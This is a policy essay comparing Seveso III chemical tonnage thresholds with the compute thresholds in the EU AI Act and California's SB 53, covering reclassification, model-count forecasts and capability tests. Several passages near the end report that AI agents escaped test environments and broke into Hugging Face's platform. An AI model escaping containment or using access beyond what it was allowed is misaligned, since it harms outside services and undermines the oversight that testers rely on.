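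Much of the uncertainty came from the safety data sheets that suppliers provide with chemicals. The researchers collected about 1,650 of them, and the data were so poor that a toxicologist's review removed more than half of the substances that had seemed to change position. For the final text, with its new named substances, they estimated a net change of between 14 fewer British sites and 4 more, with 15 to 22 sites leaving and 2 to 26 joining.

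There appears to be no published count of the sites that changed position in 2015. All operators had to check their stocks against the new list. The Commission expected this to cost industry about €1.7 million a year over five years, or roughly €200 per site each year.

### Methyl acrylate and hydrogen sulphide

The final British estimate was lower partly because the legislators gave separate entries to the substances most likely to bring in new sites, such as methyl acrylate, a flammable liquid used to make plastics. Under the old system its toxicity was classed only as "harmful", which did not count, so it had the thresholds of an ordinary flammable liquid. CLP's wider limits for vapours would have moved it into H2.

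| Rule for methyl acrylate | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) | Position of 600 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso II, as a flammable liquid | 5,000 | 50,000 | Outside the scheme |
| Seveso III, without its own entry | 50 | 200 | Upper tier |
| Seveso III, with its own entry | 500 | 2,000 | Lower tier |

The lower-tier threshold is now a tenth of the old one but ten times what it would have been in category H2. A factory storing 600 tonnes therefore entered the lower tier in June 2015, even though it held the same amount of the same liquid as before.

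The legislators gave hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, a named entry that kept its lower-tier threshold at 5 tonnes. Without the entry, the threshold would have risen to 50 tonnes because of a change in units. The old system measured a gas's lethal concentration by weight, while CLP measures it in parts per million, which in effect counts molecules. Hydrogen sulphide's molecules are light, so the new unit makes the gas look less toxic. Ammonia and boron trifluoride also received entries to keep their thresholds unchanged, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)781* (2010), a copy of the Commission's notes on its proposal.

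### When CLP reclassifies a chemical

Annex I of Seveso III refers to CLP's categories without listing the thousands of substances in them, so if the EU moves a substance from Category 2 to Category 1, its lower-tier threshold falls from 50 tonnes to 5 without any amendment to Seveso III. The exception is a substance with its own entry in Annex I.

The EU sets an official classification for some substances. For the rest, the manufacturer or importer chooses the classification, as the Seveso Expert Group explained when asked about phosphorus. White phosphorus has an official classification that brings it under the Seveso rules, but whether other forms are covered may depend on the classification on the supplier's safety data sheet. If two suppliers classify the same substance differently, two factories with the same stock could be in different tiers.

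Nitric acid shows how much an official reclassification can matter. Most of it goes into fertiliser, but dairies also use it to clean equipment and metal companies to treat steel. In May 2013, a committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended placing it in Category 1 for inhalation. According to Wilday and colleagues, solutions of 40 per cent or more would then have had thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes. Information from trade associations and companies suggested that this would bring 40 to 80 British sites into the scheme for the first time, about a tenth of them directly into the upper tier, and move about 20 others up from the lower tier.

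Wilday and colleagues doubted that the weaker nitric acid solutions belonged on the list. Accidents with the acid have mainly involved violent reactions with metals and organic materials, which release poisonous fumes. At 20°C, the pressure of nitric acid vapour above ordinary concentrated acid is about a twentieth of that above the nearly pure form. A spill of dilute acid should produce little vapour unless it reacts with something.

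In 2020 the EU adopted a milder classification than the one recommended in 2013. It put acid of up to 70 per cent in Category 3 for inhalation and only stronger acid in Category 1. A metal-treatment works with 60 tonnes of 50 per cent acid had been outside the scheme. The adopted classification brought it into the lower tier instead of the upper tier, where the 2013 recommendation would have put it.

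Under the European Union's directive, a site that enters the scheme without changing its stock has a year to send its notification and write its prevention policy. If it enters the upper tier, it has two years to produce a safety report and an internal emergency plan. If the works had crossed the threshold by buying more acid, it would have had to meet these duties beforehand. The extra time helps only if the operator notices that the classification has changed.

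### Fuel oil and bleach

Legislators can soften the effect of a reclassification by adding an entry to Annex I. They did this while negotiating Seveso III for heavy fuel oil, which power stations and cement works burn. New evidence that some of these oils were toxic to aquatic life could have brought them under thresholds of 200 and 500 tonnes, which would have put a power station with 1,000 tonnes in the upper tier.

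Instead, the legislators added heavy fuel oil to the entry for petroleum products, which has thresholds of 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes, so the power station stayed outside the directive. The reclassification took effect before Seveso III, so they also amended Seveso II from February 2014.

The legislators made a smaller concession for bleach. Solutions with less than 25 per cent sodium hypochlorite had been exempt from the environmental classification, but CLP removed this exemption. An industry survey estimated that about 200 more sites, including warehouses, could enter the scheme. The Commission preferred to accept this, at an estimated cost of €3.8 million a year to industry and authorities. The legislators instead raised the lower-tier and upper-tier thresholds from 100 and 200 tonnes to 200 and 500 tonnes for most bleach with less than 5 per cent active chlorine. A warehouse with 150 tonnes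 of household bleach is therefore outside the scheme, while a waterworks with the same amount of 12 per cent solution is in the lower tier.

The timing helped with both substances because legislators were already rewriting the list. Nitric acid was reclassified eight years after they finished, and it has no entry of its own in the list.

### Who can change the tonnages

Article 25 of Seveso III lets the Commission adapt Annexes II to VI to technical progress by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months. The changes must not substantially alter anyone's obligations. Article 25 does not cover Annex I, which contains the tonnages, so changing a tonnage takes a new law.

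Annex VI requires member states to report an accident to the Commission if it involves at least 5 per cent of a substance's upper-tier quantity. For chlorine, that quantity is 25 tonnes, so the reporting threshold is 1.25 tonnes. The Commission might be able to adjust the 5 per cent by delegated act, but it cannot change the upper-tier quantity.

The Commission had asked for much broader powers. According to EU Monitor, its 2010 proposal would have let it adapt Annex I by delegated act too. The Commission could have exempted a substance throughout the EU, and member states could have exempted individual sites under common criteria. A safeguard clause would have let the Commission add dangerous substances that the categories missed.

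The Commission argued mainly that reclassifications would keep changing the scheme's coverage and that ordinary legislation was too slow to correct the mistakes. It calculated that industry would pay about €8 million a year if reclassification increased the number of sites by 5 per cent. The safeguard clause could also have restored stricter treatment for the poisons that had dropped from "very toxic" to Category 2.

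The argument for letting the legislators decide is that a tonnage threshold determines which companies have to comply, and choosing it is partly a political judgement, as it was for petroleum products.

The final directive kept only the Article 4 procedure, under which excluding a substance still requires a new law. The directive has no equivalent procedure for adding one. By contrast, the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act.

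Yet the Commission also adopts the official classifications under CLP, after scientific advice. It can therefore cut a poison's threshold from 50 tonnes to 5 by reclassifying the substance, but it cannot cut it to 45. A classification has to follow from evidence about the substance and also determines the warning labels on every container, so the Commission could not properly change one just to bring a few more warehouses into the scheme.

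This division lets the scheme respond to new toxicity data without a new law each time. It works less well when the evidence concerns accidents, such as how far a vapour spreads or how readily a liquid burns in a large warehouse fire, because CLP describes a substance's hazards but not how much of it makes a site dangerous. The link also covers only the hazard types named in Annex I, so legislators would have to add any new type before it counted.

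### The current review

The Commission must report every four years on how the directive is working, and the first report had to assess whether the directive's scope needed to change. In that report, in 2021, the Commission found the directive effective but said it could be improved, according to Agence Europe's *Fewer major industrial accidents thanks to EU's 'Seveso III' directive*. The second report came in September 2025, and the European Commission's news article announcing it, *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), stated that sites across Europe were operating more safely.

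In July 2026, fifty years after the Seveso accident, the Commission promised to keep working to ensure the rules remain "fit for purpose". AgenSIR's *Seveso disaster* reports that the Commission cited the Lubrizol fire and a 2021 explosion at Leverkusen in Germany as evidence that risks persist. The Commission does not appear to have announced a revision of the directive or its tonnages.

A decision by the European Commission (2025) introduces a new reporting form from January 2027, and member states must send in the next round of evidence by the end of that September. The Commission's own report is due a year later. The Commission could propose a change sooner, but until the legislators agree to one, liquids like those that burned in the warehouse beside Lubrizol will generally remain outside the flammable-liquid categories, however many tonnes a site holds.

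## The dispute over moving the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds

The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold without a new law, though it cannot change a tonnage in the Seveso list. California's 10^26 threshold can change only if the state legislature passes a bill. Neither threshold had changed by early December 2026, although critics complained both that compute thresholds covered too many models and that they missed important ones.

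### Two ways to change a number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold. The new figure takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, points out that the article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

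An internal Commission note listed the review among the priorities for 2026 but gave less priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated Act of July 2026 still had the old threshold, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed a new one since.

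Companies need to know the rules before they plan a training run, which is one reason to be cautious about moving the thresholds. If the Commission lowered its threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a company halfway through a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would face duties it had not planned for. A transition period would help, like the one sites get under Seveso III when a reclassification brings them into the scheme.

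Every year, California's Department of Technology must review how the law defines a frontier model and the two classes of developer, and recommend any changes. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The legislature can ignore the recommendations. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

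Under the law, the California Department of Technology's definition of a frontier model should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", a standard the department quotes on the page where it collected public comments. The department must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

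McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26 is directly relevant to that standard, but he made it on 4 December, after the department's comment period had closed on 1 June and four weeks before the report was due. The department can still consider the disclosure because the law requires it to assess recent evidence as well as review comments.

The department must also align its recommendation with any definition in federal law, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, also uses 10^26, according to the Center for Data Innovation. If Congress passed it, the department would find it harder to recommend a different number. New York and Illinois have the same figure in their laws, and their legislatures would have to change it separately.

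Even if California decided quickly to change its threshold, the change would usually not apply until the following January. Bills there take effect then unless they pass as urgent measures with a two-thirds majority, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. A new threshold passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations in January 2027 will take about 3.5 × 10^25 by then.

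### How many models are above each threshold

The most recent full public count appears to be from April 2025, and the numbers must be much higher now. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

The most detailed forecast is by Kumar and Manning, who estimated how many released models would be above each threshold by the end of 2028.

| | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
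|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| End of 2028, 90 per cent range | 103–306 | 45–148 |

The forecast starts from the total computation that the world will use for AI. One estimate, based on past training runs, is that this total will grow 6.3-fold a year. Another, based on the supply of chips and how much of it AI companies will use, is 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the second estimate three times the weight of the first, for a combined estimate of about 4.1-fold a year.

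They then assumed that 40 per cent of this computation would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to answering users' questions, experiments and other work.

Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, was trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and about 90 per cent of the training compute in their data went into models within a factor of ten of it. They assumed that the pattern from 2017–2023 would continue. A computer program then drew models at random from each size range until they used up that range's compute.

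The result depends heavily on how much of the total goes to the largest training run. If that run takes half, at most two developers can train a model of that size, but if it takes 5 per cent, up to 20 can, and many more models cross the thresholds. Kumar and Manning let this share vary between 5 and 50 per cent, which is one reason for the wide ranges.

The forecast could be wrong in either direction. It relies on a database of notable models that leaves out many less prominent ones, so the medians are probably too low, all else equal. But many of the compute figures in such databases are outsiders' estimates, and McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute. The forecast also counts models that no developer will offer in the EU or the United States, and leaves out companies that become responsible for a model by modifying it.

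The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those figures would give about 56 in 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range but well below their median. The two forecasts are not independent, since both draw on Epoch AI's data.

Kumar and Manning's figures also suggest that the choice between the two thresholds will make less difference over time. In April 2025, a threshold of 10^25 covered about 15 times as many models as one of 10^26. By the end of 2028, on the median forecasts, it would cover only about twice as many, because most new large models would exceed both.

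### Why the same threshold can be too low and too high

An argument for raising the threshold is that, as developers spend more on training, a fixed threshold covers models further and further behind the leaders. Kumar and Manning report that the compute used for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. At that rate, a model at the threshold goes from a tenth of the compute of the largest run to a hundredth in about a year and a half.

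One argument for lowering the threshold is that, as methods improve, developers need less compute to build a model of a given ability, so more of the capable models fall below it.

The two arguments diverge quickly if the largest training run at the end of 2026 takes 10^27 operations, that maximum grows fourfold each year, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months.

| End of | A tenth of the largest run | Compute needed to match a 10^26 model from 2026 |
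|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^25 |

A legislature would raise its threshold in line with the middle column if it wanted to regulate only the leading models, or lower it in line with the last column if it wanted to regulate every model above a fixed level of ability. By the end of 2028, the first threshold would be more than a hundred times the second.

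In this projection, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at the end of 2028 would be far behind the leaders. It would also be as capable as a model trained in 2026 with 1.6 × 10^27 operations, which is more than the projection assumes for the largest run that year.

The dispute is therefore partly about what the laws are for. The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, which favours raising the EU's threshold as those models improve. California's law is harder to interpret because its standard for the definition refers to the frontier, but its idea of catastrophic risk is absolute, so 50 deaths are just as serious if the model that helped to cause them was two years behind the frontier.

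Erben and colleagues, who advised the Commission's scientific service, recommend using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better algorithms make it increasingly difficult to use compute to track a fixed level of ability. A moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, could do this. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, without anyone having to revise it.

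A moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would be difficult to apply, because most developers keep their compute figures secret and companies could not calculate it. It also would not solve the problem that McCandlish described. If the largest run is around 10^27, the threshold would be around 10^26, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would still be below it.

Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would have the same drawback. The Commission would receive fewer notifications about models well behind the frontier, but it would have to designate most of Anthropic's recent models individually to keep them in the systemic-risk class. It would have to base those designations on the other criteria for systemic risk, which its internal note gave lower priority.

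### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's objection

Anthropic wants the rules to cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for federal AI safety legislation, citing the risks of biological attacks, widespread job losses and loss of human control.

David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed 10^25 threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that leading models take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times that figure. He expects the threshold to cover developers of less capable systems, including small firms and independent developers, and to favor large companies, which could absorb the costs more easily.

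Safety rules often burden small companies more than large ones, because some of the costs are fixed. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 10 per cent for one that earns $20 million. Sacks has argued that specialised models put pressure on companies that sell closed models, because they are cheaper and faster. Anthropic is one of those companies and could benefit if its smaller competitors had higher costs.

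How far the objection applies to Anthropic's proposal depends on the definition of a large developer, which EconoTimes does not mention. Under California's $500 million revenue test, a start-up could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations without having to publish a framework. But if California simply replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in SB 53, the start-up would take on the lighter duties of a frontier developer.

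Few independent developers train models of this size from scratch, since the computing alone costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations, more than most of them can afford. They are more likely to modify models that someone else has trained, and it is unclear whether SB 53 covers a company that does only that. Lowering the threshold could therefore affect them in a way that its supporters may not intend. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below a threshold of 10^26 but above one of 10^25. Under the lower threshold, a small firm that fine-tunes it would need legal advice on whether the law applied, unless the legislature settled the question or exempted small developers.

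Developers that offer models above 10^25 in the EU, however, already have to evaluate them and report serious incidents there. A lower American threshold would add less work for them than for a company that sells only in the United States.

Sacks's comparison with 10^27 also assumes that a model with a hundredth of the compute is much less capable. That is usually true of models built by the same methods. But some of Anthropic's models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, so models from different companies can differ much less in capability than in compute.

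The same evidence raises doubts about Anthropic's figure, because DeepSeek-V3 would have been below 10^25 too. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets a little over two years of progress, after which legislators would have to lower it again.

### California's November report

Some changes would make the exact threshold less important. On 18 November 2026, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered in September through *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. California's decisions affect much of the industry because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, according to the executive order.

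The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contains the main recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents and have verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help.

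None of these recommendations would change the 10^26 figure. Standards for "all" companies would cover models below any compute threshold, including the Claude models that McCandlish described. Read literally, they would also require a university spin-off with a small model for sorting photographs to have it independently tested at every stage, which would be absurd. The legislature would therefore have to decide which duties apply to which companies, and it might well use compute or revenue again to do so.

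The governor's office justified the recommendations partly by citing dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits that description. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said SB 53 did not apply because the incident did not meet the law's "reporting threshold".

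That phrase seems to refer to the kind of harm that makes an incident reportable, not the number of training operations. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the break-in is not known to have hurt anyone. McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation. Both explanations could be right if the agents ran on a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Even then, lowering the compute threshold would not have been enough, because the incident would still not have caused the required harm. The proposal to expand incident reporting addresses this problem more directly.

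The break-in also changed some companies' positions. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America (2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

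### Regulating the developer

Another approach is to drop the threshold for individual models and regulate companies instead. A law could cover everything built by any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI development each year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

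Regulating developers rather than individual models would remove many of the difficulties with counting compute. Nobody would have to decide whether synthetic data counts, how to treat a merged model, or where one version ends and the next begins. A developer could not avoid the rules by making its training more efficient. The rules could also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as poorly isolated test systems.

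In this respect it would be closer to Seveso III, which regulates whole establishments rather than individual tanks. SB 53 already works this way in part, since it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for the whole company.

However, a company's spending and revenue are weak evidence of what it has built. The Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2, is a non-profit, and DeepSeek trained V3 for much less than its American competitors spent on comparable models. A spending or revenue threshold low enough to include such organisations would also include many companies whose AI could not cause a catastrophe. New York's original law tried to avoid this by applying its spending test only to companies that had trained a frontier model, so it still depended on a compute threshold.

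### A definition based on capabilities

The Center for Data Innovation argues that the current definitions have no strong technical basis, and it wants to replace compute thresholds with a definition based on what models can do. No model on the market had reached 10^26 when the Biden administration chose it in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. Hundreds of systems could soon meet a threshold intended for a handful.

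The center argues that including too many models imposes audits and reports on developers whose models could not cause a catastrophe, while including too few leaves dangerous models unregulated. It proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to work with companies on a definition that measures the relevant capabilities, and to update it regularly.

The table compares the options on two of the criteria that California's Department of Technology must consider, and on whether each option accounts for improvements in training methods.

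| Basis for regulation | Can a developer know before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it allow for better methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Partly, from chip records | No |
| A tenth of the largest run | Only if that figure is public | Partly | No |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Yes | Yes, from its accounts | Yes, but it misses small developers |
| Tests of capabilities | No, only a forecast | Yes, with access to the model | Yes |

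Capability tests do best on the criterion where compute fails, but they give poor early warning. Nobody can test a small sample of a model before it is trained, the way a chemist can test a few grams of a new substance before anyone stores a tonne of it. The nearest equivalents are testing smaller models built the same way or testing the model at intervals during training.

For this reason Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best available proxy before deployment, even though its link with capability has weakened. They add that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, because the field changes so fast.

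### What a classification system for AI would need

Chemical regulators do not have this argument in the same form, because CLP classifies hazards independently and Seveso III only assigns tonnages to the resulting classes. AI laws in the EU, California and New York each set a threshold as a number of operations, without any shared scale of how dangerous models are.

Capability evaluations could in principle provide hazard categories for AI models. A model might be in the top category for cyberattacks and the lowest for biology, just as a chemical can be highly toxic but not flammable. Legislators in different places could then attach their own duties to the same categories.

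Such a system would first need agreed tests. CLP can rank most poisons by their lethal dose, but there is no comparable measure of how much a model helps someone build a weapon. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the EU's Joint Research Centre and AI Office had 15 outside experts study how to classify general-purpose models. One of their six reports proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and another examines what safety benchmarks can contribute. The editors warn that there is not yet a clear scientific consensus on these issues.

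*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it. There can be good reasons for secrecy, since a developer could train a model on published questions, and the answers to some of them might help an attacker. Publishing the method of a detonation test, by contrast, doesn't make a fertiliser more likely to pass. But secrecy also prevents other governments and companies from adopting the framework. A compromise would be to publish the categories and methods but keep the questions secret.

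The results would also have to be repeatable. Suppose a model enters the top category for cyberattacks if it succeeds in at least half of its attempts at a simulated attack, and its true success rate is 45 per cent. A laboratory that runs 20 attempts has about a 41 per cent chance of putting the model in the wrong category. With 200 attempts, the chance falls to about 9 per cent, but the test costs ten times as much.

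More attempts do not help if laboratories test under different conditions, for example if one gives the model better tools or lets it reason for longer. The detonation test for ammonium nitrate avoids this by prescribing the steel tube and the explosive charge, and an AI test could likewise prescribe the tools, the instructions and the amount of inference compute. The category would then describe the model only under those conditions, and an attacker could use better tools or more compute. CLP has the same limitation, since it does not cover everything that can happen to a chemical in a fire, but a model, unlike a chemical, can become more capable whenever someone writes better software for it.

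Testing can itself be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A laboratory that tests whether a model can attack a network needs to isolate the model at least as carefully as it would a tube of explosive.

Finally, someone has to maintain the AI tests, because a test stops being useful once every new model passes it, whereas a lethal dose measured in 1990 is still valid. Under CLP, an agency and committees review evidence and recommend official classifications. Three proposals in the US Congress could create something similar for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce to evaluate advanced AI, with the power to block dangerous models. One of the three, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. None would override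 stronger state laws, so California could keep its own definition.

California is increasing the number of organisations that can test AI models, but it is not giving them a common scale to use. Under a law that Newsom signed in September, the state will approve independent organisations to assess models, and the criteria for choosing them are due by May 2027. Using these organisations is voluntary. A register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence, will follow in 2029. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

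Even with institutions in place, CLP took more than six years to fully replace the older system of chemical classification. If AI methods keep improving at the rate measured up to 2023, the compute needed for a given ability would halve more than nine times over the same length of time. Legislators who want a classification based on capabilities will therefore probably need a compute threshold, or a test of the developer's size, until that classification is ready.
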